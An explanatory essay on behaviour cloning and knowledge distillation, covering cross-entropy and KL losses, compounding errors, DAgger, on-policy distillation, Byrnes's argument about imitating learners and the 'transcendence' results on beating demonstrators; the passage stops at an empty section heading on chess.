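# Why behaviour cloning and distillation depend on a stronger teacher

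## What behaviour cloning and distillation are

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. The trainer records what a skilled driver or translator did in many situations, then adjusts a model until it predicts those actions well. Distillation replaces the person with a *teacher* model, whose outputs a *student* model learns to reproduce. Both methods are faster than trial and error because the trainer has an example of what to do at every step. Both also need a demonstrator worth copying, and researchers disagree about how far a model can get without one.

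### Copying what a demonstrator did

The trainer adjusts a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. For a self-driving car, $s$ might be a camera image and $a$ a steering angle. For a language model, $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and $a$ is the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. The *demonstrator* is the human or machine that produced the recorded behaviour.

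Training needs a number for how badly the policy predicts the demonstrator, and the standard choice is the *cross-entropy loss*. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in situation $s$, the loss is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. That comes to 0 if the policy gave the action probability 1, to 0.69 if it gave it one half, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Behaviour cloning minimises the average over $N$ recorded pairs, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters:

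$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This formula gives the demonstrator's good and bad actions equal weight. If the demonstrator acts differently at different times in the same situation, the policy with the lowest expected loss takes each action as often as the demonstrator does. The argument that a copy cannot beat its source starts from this result. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call this a common point of confusion and explain that the copy is generally not designed to outperform the expert. It has other advantages, such as being faster or not needing the expert when a decision is made.

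The standard early example of behaviour cloning is ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau first trained it, in *ALVINN* (1989), on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, rather than on a person's driving. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he trained it to imitate a person driving the van, with the camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of this, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of getting back there after a mistake. Pomerleau therefore shifted each image sideways in software, seven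 times to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering target accordingly.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the same procedure with a language model as the policy. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for everything before that token, the loss is

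$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The situation is now the prompt and the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the people who wrote the answers are the demonstrators. Otherwise nothing has changed since the van.

### Copying a model

Distillation began as a way to replace a large model with a small one that needs less computation to run. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published the method in 2006 as "model compression", and *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) describes how it works. The trainer passes unlabelled data through a large, accurate ensemble (a group of models that pool their predictions), records its scores, and trains a small network on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks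 of 2006 had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana add that a perfect mimic makes exactly the same mistakes as the model it mimics.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and explained why it works so well. A trained classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and those probabilities carry information that the correct label alone does not. For example, it will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking the BMW for a carrot. To make these small probabilities larger, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw scores by a number above 1, called the *temperature*, before turning them into probabilities. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small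 network made 146 test errors when it learned from the labels alone. When it also learned from the softened outputs of a larger network, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting.

To match a whole distribution rather than a single label, the trainer needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a teacher $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_\theta$ in the same situation $s$,

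$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The KL divergence from the teacher to the student is zero when both give every action the same probability, and positive otherwise. It differs from the cross-entropy between them only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student, so minimising one also minimises the other.

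The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose that at a crossroads the teacher turns right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. One student splits evenly between the two, and another turns right 99 times in 100. With the teacher first, as in the formula (the *forward* KL), the even student is closer, at 0.19 against 0.43. With the student first (the *reverse* KL), the decisive student is closer, at 0.18 against 0.22. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes forward KL as favouring coverage and reverse KL as favouring concentration. Forward KL becomes large when the student neglects something the teacher does, and reverse KL becomes large when the student does something the teacher hardly ever would. The experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) support this for language models: forward KL made students' outputs more varied and reverse KL made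 them less so, with every teacher tried.

A translation or an answer is a sequence of words, so a student can copy the teacher word by word or as a whole sequence. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared these two methods on machine translation. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next word along a human-written translation. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher first translates the entire training set, and the student then trains on those translations with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The student receives only text from the teacher. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, pointed out that sequence-level distillation is behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator. The formula for SFT applies unchanged, with $y$ now written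 by the teacher model.

Some researchers use these terms differently. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve "distillation" for matching full distributions and warn against confusing it with imitation, whereas Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, treat behaviour cloning as a special case of distillation. The label matters less than the access each method requires. Anyone who can query a model can collect its text, but matching its distribution requires at least some of its probabilities at every token position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16 tokens per position instead of the whole vocabulary.

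### Who writes the text

In all the methods so far, the student is trained on text it did not write. In use, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can make that text unlike anything in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Pomerleau's van had the same problem when it drifted towards the edge of the road.

*On-policy distillation* gets round this by letting the student write. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher grades every token of the answer by supplying its own probabilities for that position. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, turned this into a general scheme with two settings, the share of the training text that the student writes and the divergence that compares it with the teacher. The form that *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives as today's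 default uses student text only, and reverse KL:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the student generated $y$. Practitioners tend to use reverse KL with student-generated text and forward KL with teacher-generated text, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) stresses that the source of the text and the direction of the KL are separate choices.

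| Method | Who writes the text | What the student should match at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person | The token that the person wrote |
| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher | The token that the teacher wrote |
| Word-level (token-level) distillation | A person or the teacher | The teacher's probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities |

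Grading is harder for a teacher than demonstrating, because the teacher must know a good next step from wherever the student has ended up. Lin and colleagues checked that a strong model could do this before relying on it. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. The strong model scored 33.8 and a weak one 28.6. When the strong model took over translations that the weak one had begun, the score was 31.4, so it closed about half of the gap.

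### Learning from a score instead

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) doesn't need a demonstrator. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, whether or not anyone has ever behaved that way. The reward may come from a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a unit test, a proof checker, or a comparison with an answer key.

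*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It can be far higher than the success rate on a single attempt. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts.

### What "stronger" means

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the original purpose of distillation as training a weaker student on a stronger teacher's predictions, and the usual setting is still called "strong-to-weak" distillation. A teacher is stronger than its student if it scores higher on a stated task, regardless of either model's size or reputation.

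Kim and Rush's results show how much depends on stating the task carefully. Their English-to-German student learned from text that the teacher had produced with *beam search*, which tracks several candidate translations and picks the best at the end. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 19.5 BLEU this way. The student, with 84 million, scored 18.9 by taking the most likely word at each step. It therefore fell short of the teacher with beam search, though it beat the 17.7 that the teacher scored when it also took the most likely word at each step. The student was much worse than an undistilled network of its own size at predicting the human reference translations, but it translated better, scoring 18.9 BLEU against 14.7.

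Whether a student outperforms its teacher can also depend on the test conditions. Weltevrede and colleagues distilled one RL agent several times and averaged the copies. The average could perform significantly better than the original agent in environments not used in training.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the student can match its demonstrator depends on its capacity, how much data it has, and how well it copes with its own mistakes. The MNIST student came close, making 74 errors to its teacher's 67.

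A student can outperform each of its demonstrators individually. If one translator is good with contracts and another with medical records, a student that copies each in their specialty will beat both on a mixed test, even though one or the other could have written every sentence it produces. Similarly, if a single erratic demonstrator solves a problem one time in twenty and the student solves it every time, the student scores higher, though it does nothing that the demonstrator never did.

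A student has an ability that its demonstrators lack only if it succeeds where they would fail in any number of attempts. Measuring the demonstrators' pass@k at a large $k$ is a natural but imperfect test, since a demonstrator that fails a thousand times may still succeed in the next thousand. People can also easily mistake a gap in the training data for a gap in the demonstrator's abilities. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images on which they trained a student. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term, using a value chosen on that test set. Its teacher had seen 3s, and the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried enough information about which ones resembled a 3 for the student to recognise 3s.

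There are four competing views on whether a student needs a stronger teacher. The most cautious is that a student cannot outperform its demonstrator by copying, because the cloning loss is lowest when the two behave identically, so any further gain has to come from something else. A more hopeful view is that imitation can outperform every individual demonstrator if there are many of them and their errors differ enough to cancel out. A third view is that a weaker teacher is enough, because a capable student may already have most of the ability and need only a rough indication of how to use it. The last is that a copy of the student can become a better teacher when given extra information, more attempts or a way to check its work, and the student can then be trained on the copy's output.

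## The case that a copy cannot beat its source

There is a short proof that an ideal copy cannot beat its source, however many demonstrators it learns from. Real copies usually perform worse than an ideal one, and much of the theory of imitation learning concerns how much worse and why.

### An ideal copy scores the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the proof on the way to arguing that models can sometimes beat their demonstrators, so they had no reason to exaggerate the obstacle. They imagine $k$ demonstrators with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$. In each situation $s$, a random one of them supplies the action. The recorded actions therefore follow the average of the policies:

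$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

If the student has unlimited data and can represent any policy, the ideal student is $\bar{\pi}$, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student matches the recorded behaviour exactly.

The next step is to score it. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy over the situations in some test:

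$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\right]$$

Each probability enters this formula multiplied by a fixed number, so expected reward is linear in the policy. The reward of an average policy is then the average of the rewards:

$$R(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and that completes the proof. The result (Proposition 1 in the paper) holds for any set of demonstrators, any reward and any mix of test situations. An "action" can be an entire written answer, so the result also covers language models that write one token at a time.

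This example has two demonstrators, A and B, and two types of question that are equally common. The figures are the chances of a right answer.

| | First type | Second type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Demonstrator B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Ideal copy of both | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |

The copy does better than A on the second type of question but loses more than that on the first, so it scores below A overall. The trainer would have done better to discard B's answers. Keeping A's answers to the first type and B's to the second would be better still and would give 75%, but someone would have to know whether A or B is better at each type, and the recorded answers don't contain that information.

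The proof assumes that each demonstrator answers the same share of every type of question. One demonstrator can still answer more than another. If A supplied 80% of the answers to both types, the copy would score 57%, still short of 60%. But if A answered only the first type and B only the second, an exact copy would score 75% and beat both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to later work. The gap is probably large in practice, because people write more about what they know. The exception they study is sampling at a low temperature, which makes the copy choose its most likely action more often than the demonstrators did.

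### The loss has no term for success

The cloning loss gives good and bad actions equal weight, so the same recordings would produce the same student even if the right and wrong answers were swapped.

This matters most for actions that no demonstrator takes. Training raises the probability of the recorded action and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the others, even if one of them is better than anything the demonstrators did. If every $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is zero, so is their average, and the ideal copy never takes action $a$ in situation $s$. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model that happened to try the better action would receive a reward for it.

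Real networks don't copy their data exactly. They never give an action a probability of exactly zero, and their training data rarely contains the same situation twice. In the chess games that Zhang and colleagues used, most positions between about the sixteenth move and the endgame occur only once. The network has only one recorded move to learn from in each of these positions, so it also has to draw on similar ones. It can therefore play a move that nobody in the data played in that position, much as Hinton's student network recognised 3s without having trained on any.

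The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A student can do new things, but the loss does not favour good new things over bad ones, except to the extent that the good ones resemble what the demonstrators did elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues write that their results, which come from removing errors, are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They call the period of large language models the "era of human data" and accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people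 currently understand, so existing human data cannot contain them. Silver and Sutton conclude that agents will have to learn mostly from their own experience, through reinforcement learning. They also argue that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. This shortage is separate from the limit on what copying can achieve, which would remain even with an endless supply.

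In their best illustration, a model that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. Nearly everyone alive at the time would have made the same mistake, so averaging over more demonstrators would not have removed it.

This argument is convincing for errors that all the demonstrators share. It's less convincing for discoveries that combine known pieces. A theorem can be new even though every step of its proof uses a familiar technique, and a model that imitates the steps well might find it. Silver and Sutton's conclusion depends on how much discovery is of this kind, which is an open question.

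### Small errors in long tasks

The argument so far assumes that the student copies its teacher perfectly. A real student makes mistakes, which can lead it into unfamiliar situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from these mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Take a task of $T$ steps in which a wrong step costs at most 1, and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the student's error rate, meaning how often it departs from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Until its first mistake, the student is in exactly those situations. Its chance of making a first mistake at any point is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over all the steps, or $T\varepsilon$. After that, in the worst case, it gets every step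 wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. The expected extra cost is at most the product:

$$T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the student is right 99.9% of the time, so that $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and the task has 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the student would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per run. The bound is 10. The student would reach it only by making all its mistakes at the first step, getting that step wrong in one run out of ten and never recovering. If the errors are spread evenly over the run instead, the average is about 4.9. Roughly 90% of runs are flawless, and the others go wrong about halfway through on average and stay wrong. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

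Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related argument about language models in 2023. If each token has a chance $\varepsilon$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, a text of $n$ tokens stays acceptable with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, that is about 37%. This calculation, like Ross and Bagnell's worst case, assumes that mistakes are permanent, so it does not apply to a model that has learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. But a demonstrator who never makes a mistake provides no examples of recovery. Pomerleau could create them by shifting road images, because the correct steering direction for a shifted image is easy to compute, but most tasks have no such formula.

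Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed getting the missing examples from the demonstrator. In their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the student first learns from recordings of the demonstrator doing the task. Then the student does the task, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the student reached. The trainer adds these examples to the earlier recordings, retrains the student on the whole collection, and repeats the process.

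The benefit depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a run in which the demonstrator does everything, and hand it over to the student one step at a time. Each step handed over adds at most $u$ times the chance that the student gets that step wrong. After $T$ steps the student is doing everything, and the extra cost is at most

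$$uT\varepsilon$$

If a competent driver can always get back on course at a cost of 3, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.3. If mistakes cannot be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the student gets itself into. Those may be harder than the demonstrator's, so a student with an error rate of 0.001 in the demonstrator's situations might have a higher one in its own.

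Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The demonstrator was a person in a kart-racing game and a near-optimal planning program in Super Mario Bros. The planner is ideal because it can supply the right action in thousands of odd situations without tiring, while a person has to judge positions they would never have got into. DAgger cannot work from recordings alone. It needs the demonstrator to be available throughout training and good enough to recover from the student's mistakes.

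On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models by querying a teacher model. The approach still needs a demonstrator that can do the task, and each answer gives only what that demonstrator would do. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, pointed out that methods of this type neither need nor benefit from information about how bad an action's consequences are, and they developed a version that uses it.

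The two bounds count every departure from the demonstrator as a mistake, including any that would have improved the result. They therefore limit how far a student can fall below its demonstrator, but do not rule out that the student does better. The case for a ceiling must rest on Proposition 1 and the missing term for success. Compounding errors explain why students often fail to reach that ceiling.

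### How much the errors really compound

For years the quadratic bound was a standard reason to distrust plain behaviour cloning. In 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning works better than the bound suggests, at least under favourable conditions. The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how small the error becomes once a student has trained on $n$ complete demonstrations.

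The answer depends on the loss. Earlier analyses assumed that the student minimises the number of steps at which it disagrees with the demonstrator. In practice, nearly everyone minimises the cross-entropy loss, which Foster and colleagues call the log loss. Summed over a run, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to all the demonstrator's actions in that run. A student that minimises it therefore fits whole runs, and its chance of ever leaving the demonstrator's path shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, however long the runs are.

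Foster and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $B$, the demonstrator $\pi^*$ always does the same thing in the same situation, and the student can become any one of $|\Pi|$ policies, including the demonstrator's. Combining two of their results, the trained student $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \frac{8B \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

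with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the expected total reward of a run. The number of steps $T$ does not appear. If the reward is 1 for solving a problem and 0 for failing, the same number of demonstrations is enough for a solution of 50 steps or 500. If there is a reward at every step, $B$ grows with $T$ and the shortfall can grow too, but in proportion to $T$ rather than to its square.

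Their experiments fit the theory. They trained students to copy a simulated walking robot over runs of 50 to 500 steps and an expert at the Atari game *Beam Rider* over runs of 50 to 300, scaling the reward so that longer runs did not count for more. The students' shortfall did not depend on run length for the robot, and it fell slightly with longer runs in the Atari game. Results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

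Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, being able to query the demonstrator during training cannot improve on cloning with the log loss. In practice, though, on-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning. They accept that this advantage is probably real and think existing theory is too coarse to explain it. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations, each dropping one of the favourable conditions.

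Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop the assumption that the demonstrator's actions are the ones the student should learn. People make slips, and a teacher model that samples its tokens at random sometimes picks a bad one. Their demonstrator follows a good policy $\pi^*$ most of the time and some other policy $\nu$ in a fraction $\eta$ of its steps:

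$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

The student learns only from this noisy behaviour but has to score as well as the clean policy. With recordings alone, it needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With $\eta = 0.2$, a 31-step demonstration is free of slips about one time in a thousand, and one twice as long is free of them about one time in a million.

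If the student can consult the noisy demonstrator during training, the number of rounds grows at most with the square of the run's length, provided the trainer knows what the noise is like. If the clean policy is deterministic and the noise is mild, the number need not grow with length at all, even when the trainer doesn't know the noise's details. Consulting the demonstrator helps because the student is the one acting, so a slip by the demonstrator spoils only one piece of advice, which advice from other runs can outweigh. In a recording the demonstrator is acting, so a slip at step 3 changes the rest of the run, and the recording never shows the right continuation.

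Sriraman and colleagues tested this on two tasks, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving grade-school maths problems. Their version of on-policy distillation did far better than cloning when the noise was high and about as well when it was low. The result is also awkward for the cautious view, because a student that reaches the clean policy outperforms the noisy demonstrator that taught it. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because the student is not an exact copy. Training adds the same noise to the student's policy before comparing it with the demonstrator's, but the student acts without that noise. This requires assumptions about which part of the behaviour is noise, and those come from the trainer rather than the demonstrations. Even then, the student can only become as good as the demonstrator would be without the noise.

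The other favourable condition is that the student can represent the demonstrator's policy. A small network may be unable to match a large one, and a robot with a single camera cannot react to something that a human driver heard. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* (2026) found that when the student could represent the expert, plain cloning was enough to match the expert's performance on reasoning tasks and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. This counts against the usual explanation that on-policy training does better because it stops errors from accumulating. When the student cannot represent the expert, the paper proves that the information in recordings alone limits what the student can learn. Training in which the student can query the expert can still lead to high reward if the mismatch between them has the right structure. The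 student then earns the reward in a way that suits its own abilities, without behaving much like the expert.

Both explanations are plausible for language models, but in different cases. A small model may well be unable to represent a much larger teacher. Sriraman and colleagues point out that this cannot fully explain the advantage of on-policy distillation, which also appears when the teacher and student have the same architecture. Noise could explain the advantage in that case.

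The quadratic bound is therefore a poor general argument against cloning. Errors need not compound if the demonstrator is reliable and the student is large enough to represent the demonstrator's behaviour. When errors do compound, the known remedies require a demonstrator that can respond to the situations the student reaches, so the student still depends on someone who can do the task.

### Copying a learner without its learning

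All of this compares the student with demonstrators whose ability stays the same, but people and some programs improve with practice. A model that matched every human expert when it was trained would fall behind if the experts kept learning and it did not. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that this does happen, because copying a learner's behaviour does not copy its learning process.

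His main example is a *deep Q-network*, a type of program that became known in 2013 for learning to play Atari games by trial and error. The network estimates how much future score each possible move is worth. As it plays, it compares its estimates with what happens next and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. It starts from random play and can become very good without examples of competent play.

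Suppose that a trainer teaches a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as the Q-network learns the game *Breakout* over a million steps. The trainer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it play the moves it predicts. The transformer may well play as the Q-network did at some stage of the Q-network's training. But Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the Q-network would, or arrive at strategies absent from its training data.

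Byrnes's reason is that the Q-network improved through millions of changes to its weights, each building on earlier ones. The transformer's weights are frozen, so to continue the process it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its *activations*, the temporary values it computes each time it predicts a move. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching every possible program and finding the Q-network's own learning algorithm, but training a real transformer can only find the closest match among transformers. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation learning.

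He draws the same conclusion about people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a subject outside its training data. He makes an exception for short stretches of learning, because earlier research had shown that a transformer's activations can imitate a few steps of weight changes. He also says he is not claiming that language models are unintelligent or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

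One line of research appears to refute him. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin and colleagues (2022) recorded the entire training histories of reinforcement learning agents, including their clumsy first attempts. They trained a transformer to predict each next action from a long stretch of the preceding history. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved over successive attempts at new tasks, and they concluded that it had learned a learning algorithm.

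Byrnes regards this as misleading. He says the whole line of research fails to separate how to do the task from how to learn, either of which a student might pick up from a teacher. Someone who has watched a friend spend an hour working out a video game can finish it in minutes, but only because they now know the solution. A student that improves faster than its teacher did may likewise be recalling what worked. To test this, Byrnes proposed cutting off the recorded histories well before the teacher stops improving and seeing whether the student goes on to do better than anything it was shown.

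In the discussion that followed, one commenter offered a graph from a later paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, as evidence that a student had done this. Byrnes objected that the student had probably trained on much more of the teacher's history than the graph showed. The commenter agreed and withdrew the claim, but still thought that related results showed some real learning on unfamiliar tasks. Another commenter had trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on 50 steps of the rule, the network could continue correctly to step 100.

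That last case shows that copying a learning rule is possible when the rule is simple. This one requires little more than keeping a count and an average for each machine, which is far simpler than making millions of changes in a large network. However, Byrnes's case against the published papers rests partly on what they don't report. He argues that researchers who had seen a student invent better strategies than its teacher would have presented that as their main result. This argument is reasonable but not strong evidence, and nobody in the discussion named a paper that had run his test.

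A more fundamental objection is that a language model can reason in writing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them in only one direction, which limits how many steps of thought it can take before it produces a token. One commenter argued that writing removes this limit, because the model can write down the result of one pass through the layers and start the next pass from it. A thousand tokens allow a thousand times as many steps in sequence. The model could work out a new concept, write itself a good explanation, and rely on it from then on. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that are especially easy for it to use.

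Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to read without any change to its weights. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the book. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is, and the model has to work through all of this from the beginning in the single pass it gets for each token. Writing notes for itself doesn't help, in his view, because it can't understand the notes any more than it can understand the textbook. A human student who spends months on the same book is changed by it, and can later understand a sentence on eigenvectors at a glance.

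The commenter conceded that present models would fail this test, and that Byrnes would be right if no text could explain the subject to a model in a single pass. But they thought such a text might exist for a near-future model, particularly one that had learned to write for itself. They also questioned how much the test matters, because fields such as machine learning and statistics already have well-developed concepts, and a model that knows them all might automate most AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

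Other commenters pointed out that Byrnes's argument is about transformers, since a frozen transformer would face the same difficulty however it had been trained, while a network that carried a large internal memory from step to step might not. Byrnes agreed that such a network could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doubted that anyone could train it to do so, or afford to run it. He has also said that his claim covers models trained by reinforcement learning, as long as their weights are frozen when the new learning is supposed to happen. His objection to imitation is therefore one case of a broader claim about learning without weight changes. It rests on a testable prediction, but by his own account nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment.

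## The case that imitation can beat every single demonstrator

Proposition 1 applies to a student that makes each mistake as often as its demonstrators did. A student that instead takes whichever action it considers most probable avoids mistakes that the demonstrators made only occasionally, and it can score higher than any of them. Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*. They proved that it can happen and produced it in chess.

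### Choosing the most probable action

The temperature, written $\tau$, controls how strongly the student favours its most probable action:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

Hinton and colleagues used temperatures above 1 to make small probabilities larger, while temperatures below 1 make them smaller. If a student gives one chess move a probability of 60% and another 40%, it plays the first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that it plays the first move approaches 100%.

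This amounts to a vote. Suppose ten demonstrators each have a fixed answer to a question. A model that copies them exactly gives each answer a probability equal to the share of demonstrators who chose it, so its most probable answer is the one with the most votes. A demonstrator whose answer varies splits their vote in proportion to how often they give each answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, which can be far less than half.

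Their Proposition 2 gives the condition under which a low temperature is enough for transcendence. The student beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it also beats that demonstrator when it always takes its most probable action. Two further propositions describe cases in which the most probable action is good enough.

Proposition 3 has a single demonstrator, who knows the best action but in a fraction $\rho$ of cases picks at random from all the actions. With 20 possible answers and $\rho = 0.9$, this demonstrator gives the right answer 14.5% of the time and each wrong answer 4.5% of the time. A student that always chooses the demonstrator's most probable answer is right every time. With unlimited data, the same is true for any $\rho$ below 1. The mistakes must be random, because if the demonstrator made the same mistake every time, the student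 would copy it.

In Proposition 4, each of several demonstrators is perfect in one speciality and guesses at random in the others. Suppose there are ten demonstrators, and each question has 30 possible answers, one of which is right. In any speciality, the right answer gets 13% of the votes (10% from the specialist and 3% from lucky guesses), and each wrong answer gets 3%. On a test that covers all ten specialities equally, each demonstrator scores 13% and the student scores 100%.

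Real people who don't know an answer rarely guess at random, which matters in the example from the previous section. On each question of the first type, demonstrator A had a 90% chance of being right and B had a 30% chance. Their copy gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so the right answer always wins the vote. On the second type, A had a 30% chance and B had 60%, so the copy gives the right answer only 45%, and it loses if more than 45% goes to a single wrong answer.

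| How the copy answers | First type | Second type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 1 | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Most probable answer, wrong answers scattered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most probable answer, wrong answers to the second type all the same | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If all the wrong answers are the same, the vote does worse than both sampling and A alone, who scores 60%. But the right answer still wins if the most common wrong answer makes up less than about 82% of the wrong answers, so the errors don't have to be completely independent.

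### Chess players below a rating ceiling

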